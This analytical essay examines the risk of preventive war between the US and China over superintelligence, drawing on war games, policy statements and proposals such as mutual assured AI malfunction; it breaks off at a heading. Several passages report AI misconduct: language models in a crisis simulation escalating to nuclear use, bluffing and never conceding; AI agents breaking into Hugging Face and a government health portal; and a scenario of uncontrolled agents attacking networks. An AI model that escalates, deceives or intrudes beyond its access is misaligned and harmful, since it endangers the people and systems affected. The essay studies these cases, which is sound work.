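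The most relevant evidence comes from nuclear-armed rivals, but there have been very few. The main pairs are the United States and Russia, the United States and China, Russia and China, India and Pakistan, India and China, and the United States and North Korea. None has fought a preventive war. But even if each pair had faced a 40 percent chance of one over its whole history, there would have been about a one in twenty chance that all six avoided it. The true chance of war was probably much lower, because several of these pairs went through repeated crises without a preventive attack. However, none of those crises involved a government that expected to lose within months its ability to retaliate.

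## War games and simulated crises

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that seemed about to reach superintelligence, so researchers have used war games to study the decision. Players act as governments or companies and respond to an invented crisis. Most games about AI have used experts, officials and students as players, while some recent simulations have used language models.

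### What a war game can reveal

The RAND report *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) recommends games for problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they affect one another. Players come up with options that an analyst working alone might miss. They also misunderstand each other, and the organizers can work out why because they can see both sides' plans. Games can also trace a chain of reactions. In one sequence from the game Intelligence Rising, China blocks Taiwan's chip exports, American AI companies slow down, and the American response makes the world less stable even though the two sides contain the conflict.

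These games can't be used to estimate the probability of war. The players don't run countries, and they lose nothing if they choose badly. The designers also influence how likely an attack is to succeed. If a cyberattack on a rival's laboratory works on any die roll above two, sensible players will try it more often than if it needs a six, so the number of attacks partly depends on the odds the designers chose. Playing the game a thousand times would show precisely how often such players attack under those rules, but a president might still behave differently. Rich Girven writes that the goal of RAND's games is "not prediction but preparedness".

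### Governments that fall behind

Intelligence Rising began as a free-form role-playing exercise, and its creators turned it into a structured game in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three of the game's facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

The players divide into four teams. Two play governments, typically those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. A turn covers two years. In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides how to spend its AI research effort, without knowing what the others are choosing. It can keep either decision secret. The facilitator then uses dice and each team's scores for soft, military and cyber power to work out the results. Research advances through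 four levels, and the last is "radically transformative AI", which in this game means AGI or a comparably advanced set of AI services. A team that builds it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

Five of the games were played at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in the risks of AI. In the other games, most groups had eight to twelve players, from universities, think tanks, AI companies and elsewhere. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

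In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the last level. The attacker was usually a government working with a company from its own country. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt Alphabet's research or steal the result. Teams rarely used much military force before the end of the game, except over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and take over its chip factories. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. War never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centers and safety research and gave everyone a reason to deploy AI in a hurry.

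Besides fearing domination, the rival government sometimes attacked because the leading companies had neglected safety and it thought their AI was dangerous. Players representing China attacked over safety more often, especially when two American companies were racing each other.

Attacks did not happen in every game. Several teams often reached the last level on the same final turn, so no team had a lead for the others to attack. But each new system carried its own risk of failure, and one failure was enough to cause a bad outcome. If each of two systems had a one-in-six chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be about 31 percent. Late in the game, one side often led in AI while the other led in hacking, and the better hackers could copy the leader's work instead of destroying it.

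Agreements rarely lasted. In the few games where teams agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with large research resources was not. Most negotiations near the end of a game failed for lack of time. In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team the option to delay its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, and no team took it. In Abraham and colleagues' model, cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the last. This is one reason to expect so little cooperation in games, which always have a last round, though an AI race might not have an obvious one.

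The facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI as the years went by. They think a government in second place would feel justified in attacking unless a treaty already guaranteed its independence. They also ask what would stop the winner from breaking such a treaty, which is Powell's commitment problem.

It is unclear how often the losing side attacked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write "often" in their summary and "quite a few games" in their detailed results, while Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) uses "sometimes". The facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. Their observations are good evidence that well-informed people can persuade themselves to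 launch such an attack, but not of how often they do.

### How players judged a Chinese lead

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much shorter. Ten to sixteen players meet for two hours, usually playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis unfolds over two turns, and the players recommend what the president should do. Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, and the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

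Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six sessions that began with the news that American intelligence had learned of a Chinese Communist Party plan to spend $200 billion on a crash program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed that its own AI had reached AGI and asked the government for support.

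Players had to decide whether to believe these claims. China's timetable would hold only if money could produce AGI within a year, and a company seeking government help has a reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to find out whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

Players often suggested speeding up American AI by investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Other options were to act against China's progress or to seek an entente with China.

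Players' choices depended largely on what they thought a Chinese lead would mean. Those who believed that AGI would reward whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures, and were more willing to consider steps that could destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would have given up some American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players, some of them experienced policymakers, had heard the same briefing but disagreed about which danger was worse. The game models also differ on this question.

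A second RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, came closer to the conditions for a preventive attack. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in 2025, with RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, China has built an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in software. American spies, who have long relied on such flaws to get into Chinese networks, begin to lose access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telephone networks, as well as Taiwan. The evidence points to China but does not prove it is responsible.

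Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use the remaining access before it was gone. Some suggested stealing the system. Several called the choice "use-it-or-lose-it" and feared a lasting change in the balance of power more than a temporary setback. Players recommended these actions even though they had little reliable information about what the Chinese system could do or how far comparable American systems had come.

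Cyber Surprise gave players a stronger reason to attack than Two Moonshots did. In Two Moonshots, the Chinese program was a year from its goal and an American company might already have reached it. In Cyber Surprise, the United States was losing its position and its best means of attack at the same time, and would have lost both by waiting. The scenario also included attacks on American companies, so some players may have wanted to retaliate as much as to prevent anything.

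### Not knowing who attacked

Part of the appeal of sabotage is that the victim may not be able to prove who did it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players represented the United States, which was hit by a huge cyberattack with no clear source. Over four sessions, Smith and colleagues found that players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system out of human control. About a week later in the story, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack. If the president had already struck China, the strike would have hit a country that was not responsible.

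This uncertainty makes sabotage riskier than it looks. A government that secretly damaged a rival's data center might escape blame, but the rival might also guess who did it, or blame that government for accidents it didn't cause. AI systems fail for many ordinary reasons, and a frightened government could mistake any of these failures for an attack.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven further games, held from June 2025 to April 2026. In the games, China used propaganda to exploit American anger over AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart in time to respond. RAND wrote the Chinese attacks into the scenario, so the games are not evidence that China would carry them out, but they suggest that a victim might take a long time to identify its attacker.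 That delay might help a saboteur escape punishment, but it could also give both governments time to calm down.

### Language models as heads of state

Defense and foreign ministries are studying how AI might help with decisions in a crisis, and several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play the leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models of the time tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

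*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a side's choice with a more violent action, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

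The percentages below show how often each model reached at least the given level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so Gemini's 7 percent is one war and GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two. Gemini chose its war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. In his main text, Payne attributes both of GPT-5.2's wars to the accident rule, which made its already extreme choices more extreme, but in some footnotes he describes the wars as GPT-5.2's own decisions.

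GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every match against the other two models without a deadline but won 75 percent with one. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne cautions that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

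The deadline results resemble the logic of preventive war, and Claude's reasoning was similar in a scenario about a shift in power. Playing a declining state on the last of 40 turns, it announced a show of nuclear force but actually threatened a strategic attack. Its reason was that accepting the rival's gains would weaken the state's position around the world.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and none of the models ever chose one. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9 percent of the time. Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender, or that they treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The rules may also have contributed. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so a concession moved a model closer to defeat, whereas two real governments can both gain from a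 compromise.

These results do not predict what human leaders would do. A language model has no family or country to lose in a nuclear war. People have also backed down in nuclear crises, as Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Payne considers simulations with AI useful for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

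The results matter more for a leader who asks a model for advice. A model that never suggests a concession may leave out the best option. An official who mentions a deadline might get much more warlike advice than one who describes the same crisis without it. If both governments relied on such models, the models might tell each that the other was about to back down. Newer models may behave differently, but Payne has published his code, so other researchers can repeat the test on them.

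### How far the designers decided the outcome

Human players were most inclined to attack when a rival seemed about to gain a permanent lead. In Intelligence Rising they attacked when the leader was about to reach the last level, and in Cyber Surprise they called for sabotage as American access to Chinese networks disappeared. They were more restrained when the decisive point seemed further away, when both sides reached it together, or when they thought the AI itself was the greater danger.

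In the more aggressive cases, the designers had supplied many of the beliefs that made attacking attractive. The rules of Intelligence Rising make radically transformative AI possible within the length of a game. Cyber Surprise began with a briefing that the balance was already shifting, and Payne's scenarios set the deadlines. Two Moonshots left players to decide whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, and they disagreed about what to do. Real leaders would face a similar question, probably with worse information and more time to argue. The comparison is rough because the exercises had different players and few sessions, but it suggests that the risk of attack depends heavily on whether leaders believe superintelligence would bring dominance.

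The games also leave out most of the consequences of attacking. In RAND's exercises, the players advise an American president, and RAND writes the scenario for the second turn beforehand, so no Chinese team can retaliate for the sabotage the players recommend. Teams in Intelligence Rising do face a response, but they tend to attack near the end, when little time is left for them to suffer from it. A president would have to live with the consequences, and American presidents rejected preventive attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs partly because of what might follow.

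Players also preferred hacking and sabotage to bombing, so the games make a preventive cyberattack seem more plausible than an air raid on a data center. These results are compatible with Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that preventive war is unlikely, because the games begin in a crisis that may never occur.

RAND's newer game, Breakwater, examines preventive attack directly. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), its purpose is to study when competitors in an AI race would use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow a rival down, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND presents its results so far as initial observations and hypotheses. Such a game would be most informative if the organizers gave similar groups the same crisis but different estimates of when AGI would arrive. If the groups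 then attacked at different rates, the estimates would be the likely cause, even if neither rate reliably predicted what a government would do.

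## What the United States and China say and do

Like many players in the war games, some American officials now talk about AI as a contest in which one side could gain a permanent lead. Chinese officials rarely do. Both governments have made decisions about chips that are hard to explain if they think superintelligence will soon let one country dominate the other.

### American talk of dominance

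In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so its goal was close to superintelligence. It wanted multiyear contracts for AI and data-center companies and the highest priority rating in the defense supply system. Congress did not create the program. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had produced little evidence of a similar program in China.

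A year later, President Trump also compared the Genesis Mission's ambition to the Manhattan Project's in his order launching it. But the mission has the more ordinary purpose of speeding up research by giving scientists AI tools built on government data and supercomputers.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain most from the technology, economically and militarily. Much of it concerns deregulation, data centers, electricity and exports of American AI to allies. Dominance in this sense is milder than a decisive strategic advantage, because a country that lost the race would lose sales and influence but could still defend itself.

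In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, because the leading models were close in ability and none was pulling ahead by improving itself. Anyone who agreed with him had little reason to fear sudden domination by China.

Officials sounded more alarmed in 2026. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads much of the administration's policy toward China, called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On September 8 he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He also suggested that America's large defense budget would not protect the country.

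This is very close to the belief that the argument for a race requires. But Bessent did not explain how AI would make the defense budget useless. His remarks also seemed to be aimed at Americans who object to data centers near their homes, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. White House references to American leadership in SI therefore mean AI in general, and are not evidence that officials expect superintelligence in the sense used here. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed any "globalist regulation", but added that "we have to watch it". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb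 in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he told Fox News the same week that he and Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. These remarks suggest that he wants to stay ahead in AI but has not decided how dangerous it is.

### What chip policy reveals

Governments lose money and votes by imposing export controls, so the controls are better evidence of what they believe than speeches are. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that it had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A few weeks later the Commerce Department blocked sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. It gave military reasons, including the use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, and did not mention superintelligence.

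Most ways of racing, such as building data centers, strengthen the United States without weakening China. Export controls on chips hold China back directly, so Chinese officials can see them as hostile even if the United States only wants to protect itself.

The worst precedent is Japan in 1941, when the United States cut off its oil. Japanese leaders calculated that their reserves would last only about two years, and they chose to fight while they still could. China is in a much better position and has less need to risk a war, because it makes chips of its own and has nuclear weapons. But Japan's case shows that a trade restriction can make a country expect to decline, which makes a preventive attack attractive.

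American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its second-best line, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that expected to lose its independence if China pulled ahead would be unlikely to sell China chips that would help it do so. Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese companies that buy American chips will remain dependent on them and develop fewer of their own. That may be right, but the strategy suits a long commercial contest and makes little sense if the contest could end within a year or two.

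The United States tightened its policy again in November 2026 with a rule restricting Chinese companies' chip purchases and remote rental of computing power, including in data centers abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which suggests that officials concerned with strategy had gained influence. However, the rule also followed a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia, which Beijing called a smear, and China can still buy the H200 under license.

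China has bought few H200 chips. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had a political interest in playing down the sales, and Chinese companies may be getting better chips through smuggling or rental. But if Beijing thought superintelligence was close, it would have strong reason to let its companies buy all the H200s they could. Giving up computing power now to become self-sufficient later makes sense only if Beijing expects to have time before superintelligence arrives.

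### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese policy documents are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services and government. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for AI development to be strongly oriented toward applications.

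There are good strategic reasons to emphasize adoption. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in Technology and the Rise of Great Powers (2024) that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it widely, not necessarily those that invent it. He also thinks China has been weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. If Chinese planners agree, their adoption targets are a way of competing for power.

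Other evidence points toward a race. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either AGI or general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, led by William Hannas, described a state-backed effort in Wuhan to reach AGI by using AI throughout the city instead of relying on ever larger language models. If they are right, some of what looks like adoption is also AGI research.

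American agencies also accuse Chinese companies of copying. The Straits Times reports that on September 8 the FBI and two other agencies said DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Copying on this scale suits the "fast follower" strategy that Karl Mueller described.

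Xi described something similar at the White House on September 24. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he compared economic competition to a race without winners and losers, in which each side tries to catch up with the other. He had obvious diplomatic reasons to say this to his host, but the adoption targets and the weak demand for H200s fit his description better than they fit a secret crash program.

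On this evidence, Beijing is mainly spreading AI through its economy, while some of its leading companies pursue AGI with the state's approval. That could change quickly, because a crash program could use the same engineers and data centers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks this makes cooperation on AI harder, though it also gives China less reason to attack.

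### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has criticized the idea of an AI race for years. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and makes cooperation look naive. His 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" disputes the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. He argues that AI companies and their political allies use the claim to resist regulation and win government support.

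In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold services to the American military, took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. In March OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies lost the right to train on copyrighted work.

A company can profit from warning about a rival and still be right, as arms manufacturers were before some wars. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about China's behavior is stronger, and the adoption targets and chip purchases mostly support it. But even a false story could start a real race, as Rendall and colleagues warned.

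Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made arguments relevant to both sides of this dispute. In "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" (January 2025), he argued that if controls kept China from getting millions of chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI could help build better AI. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), he wrote that AI had started to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

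Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should control its pace. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary. Bessent had given the usual objection earlier that week, in a remark quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." This objection assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that Chinese laboratories would slow down considerably without new American models to learn from. Bessent is still partly right, because China would probably close some of the gap if American companies stopped developing new models altogether.

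Opinions in the industry can change quickly. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, once warned mainly about losing to China. In November 2026 he published an essay, "Superintelligence is Arriving", in which, according to VOA, he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. In the game models, this kind of change in belief could turn the race into a stag hunt.

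Chinese commentators have noticed the American rhetoric. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit. Gao does not speak for the government, but his remark is unusually close to the logic of preventive action. He did not suggest attacking anyone, and the means he mentioned were China's open models and its control of rare earth minerals.

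### Taiwan

By common estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all of those Nvidia designs. American AI therefore depends on an island that China claims and might try to take by force. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its production is still in Taiwan.

The disputes over Taiwan and AI are connected in several ways. American export controls work partly because the Taiwanese company TSMC refuses to make the best chips for Chinese customers, which gives Beijing a technological grievance about Taiwan in addition to its older political one. A war over Taiwan's status would also cut off American AI companies' supply of chips. And if the Chinese government feared losing the AI race, it could slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, without hitting any target on American soil. Washington would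 have trouble telling whether such a blockade was about sovereignty or AI, and therefore what concession would end the crisis.

An attack on Taiwan, however, would be a slow way to stop superintelligence. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and the United States has about sixteen times China's computing power. Even if a war stopped all American growth while China doubled its computing power every year, China would need four years to catch up. An American company on the verge of an intelligence explosion could continue on its existing machines. A blockade would therefore make more sense to a government that expected a contest lasting many years than to one that had just learned its rival was months from superintelligence.

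Capturing the factories would be even less useful. They depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, and engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. China also buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, so losing them would damage its own economy.

Taiwan came up at every summit in 2026. In May, Xi reportedly warned Trump in private that mishandling the issue could lead to direct conflict, according to Sentinel Assam's *White House unveils United States-China accords on trade and Iran*. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* reports that the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet and that Trump called a large arms sale to the island a "negotiating chip". In November, according to the Chinese account, Trump told Xi that the United States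 does not support Taiwanese independence.

These concessions probably make war less likely in the short run. If Beijing is slowly getting what it wants over Taiwan, it gains by waiting, much like the declining state in the earlier bargaining model when its rival offers enough. But the concessions could also lead Beijing to doubt that the United States would defend Taiwan.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

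The two governments first held official talks on AI risk in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese delegation treated American concerns about uncontrolled AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that November to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control.

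The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer networks alarmed officials in both capitals. The administration raised the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, and the two sides announced one during Xi's visit to Washington in September. This is good evidence that the two governments can change their minds about AI within weeks when they see a dangerous capability. They feared what AI could do to both of them, which is easier to discuss than the fear of being dominated.

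The United States and China described the results of the May summit differently. Washington emphasized the deals it had made, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine, according to Liu (2026) in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*. In September the two governments used different names for the technology itself. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their official texts side by side.

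| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trade deals, and "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity | A new doctrine for relations between the two countries |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in any major military operation | The two should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

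Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in names would matter only if officials had to agree on which systems the dialogue covers. The two sides differ more seriously on what the talks are for. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi spoke of a responsibility to manage it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

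Each side also suspects the other's motives for talking. Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the dialogue because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). If Beijing thinks that Americans negotiate only out of weakness, it may wait for a better offer. Taiwanese and American analysts suspect that Beijing is using the summits to gain time. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* reports that Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, described Beijing's goal as "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Kuo's account is mildly reassuring about the risk of war, because a government that expected to be helpless soon would not want to drag things out.

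The incident channel could prevent some kinds of accidental conflict. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Similar break-ins have already happened. In July nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal. If an American agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers by accident, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that the attack was unintended.

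Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government that had attacked on purpose would send the same message. The warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion and included technical details that helped stop it. Triolo points out that both countries would first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other.

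Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place separately from the summit.

After the leaders met on November 19, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. This would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control. With nothing in writing, each side can decide for itself which operations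 count as "major."

These measures deal with accidents and automated decisions. None of them limits what either country may build, so they do little to reassure a government that fears what its rival's AI will be able to do next year. The good relations also depend heavily on two people. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi, "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and neither man can be sure how the other's successor will use a more powerful AI.

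### What surveys have asked

No one appears to have published a survey on whether officials in either country think superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, or on whether the public would support an attack on a rival's AI facilities. The closest survey questions are about speed and safety. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. Given a choice, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

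That is a large majority, but the question did not mention China. A question about slowing down while China continued would test the race argument more directly, and support for the rules might well be lower. We would learn less about policy from surveys of the Chinese public, because China's leaders do not face competitive elections and people may be cautious about disagreeing with the government.

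### Public statements and private fear

American officials contradict one another in public, so one can find a quotation to support almost any view of what Washington believes. Chinese officials speak more uniformly, but their statements mostly reflect what the Communist Party wants people to hear. Neither government has much reason to say it is afraid, because doing so might encourage its rival or frighten investors. A government considering sabotage would also want to keep its plans secret.

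In the early Cold War, officials under Truman and Kennedy considered preventive attacks more seriously than the public knew. The lack of public threats against data centers today is therefore weak evidence that nobody has considered attacking them.

Alarming speeches are also weak evidence of fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst in Beijing sees a 30 percent chance that American leaders really fear Chinese domination. Bessent then says that nothing else would matter if China won. A frightened government might say this 80 percent of the time, and one that only wanted support for data centers might say it 60 percent of the time. The analyst should raise the estimate only to about 36 percent. Suppose also that a frightened government would sell China advanced chips 10 percent of the time and a calm one 50 percent of the time. An analyst who knew of the sales but not the speech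 should lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 8 percent.

Decisions that require sacrifices are better evidence of what a government fears than speeches are. If either government came to fear domination by the other, it would probably stop selling the other useful technology, move its most important data centers to protected sites, and put its leading laboratories under military security. Some of these steps would also be sensible precautions against ordinary spies and hackers, so a rival that saw them might still not know whether fear of domination was the reason.

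## Proposals to prevent war during the transition

Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways a government can avert an attack on its AI program. It can protect its data centers and laboratories so that an attack would probably fail, it can threaten to retaliate, or it can give its rival reasons to prefer peace, such as shared technology or more openness. In the earlier bargaining example, protection reduces what an attacker can gain now, the threat of retaliation increases the losses it would expect from war, and reassurance improves what it can expect later. Some of the strategies researchers have built on these ideas would weaken one cause of war while strengthening another.

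### Sabotage as a deterrent

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and might endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would have little reason to start one.

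The three men thought the world was already close to this situation, because AI projects are easy to damage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the reasons. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A country could fix these weaknesses, but the time and money spent would slow its AI development.

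Sabotage could range from covertly disrupting the training of a model to destroying data centers. Under MAIM, these options form an escalation ladder, so a government would begin with small measures and turn to larger ones only if its rival carried on. To keep the arrangement stable, governments would tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, open their own projects to some inspection, and avoid protecting them so heavily that the protection looked like a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

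Powell's condition for war is a coming shift in power too large for the two sides to settle by bargaining. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to prevent that shift, so neither side would have to trust the other's promises about what it would do with superintelligence. But each country would have to stay ready to attack the other while remaining vulnerable to attack, which could make preemptive war more likely in a crisis.

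### Where to draw the line

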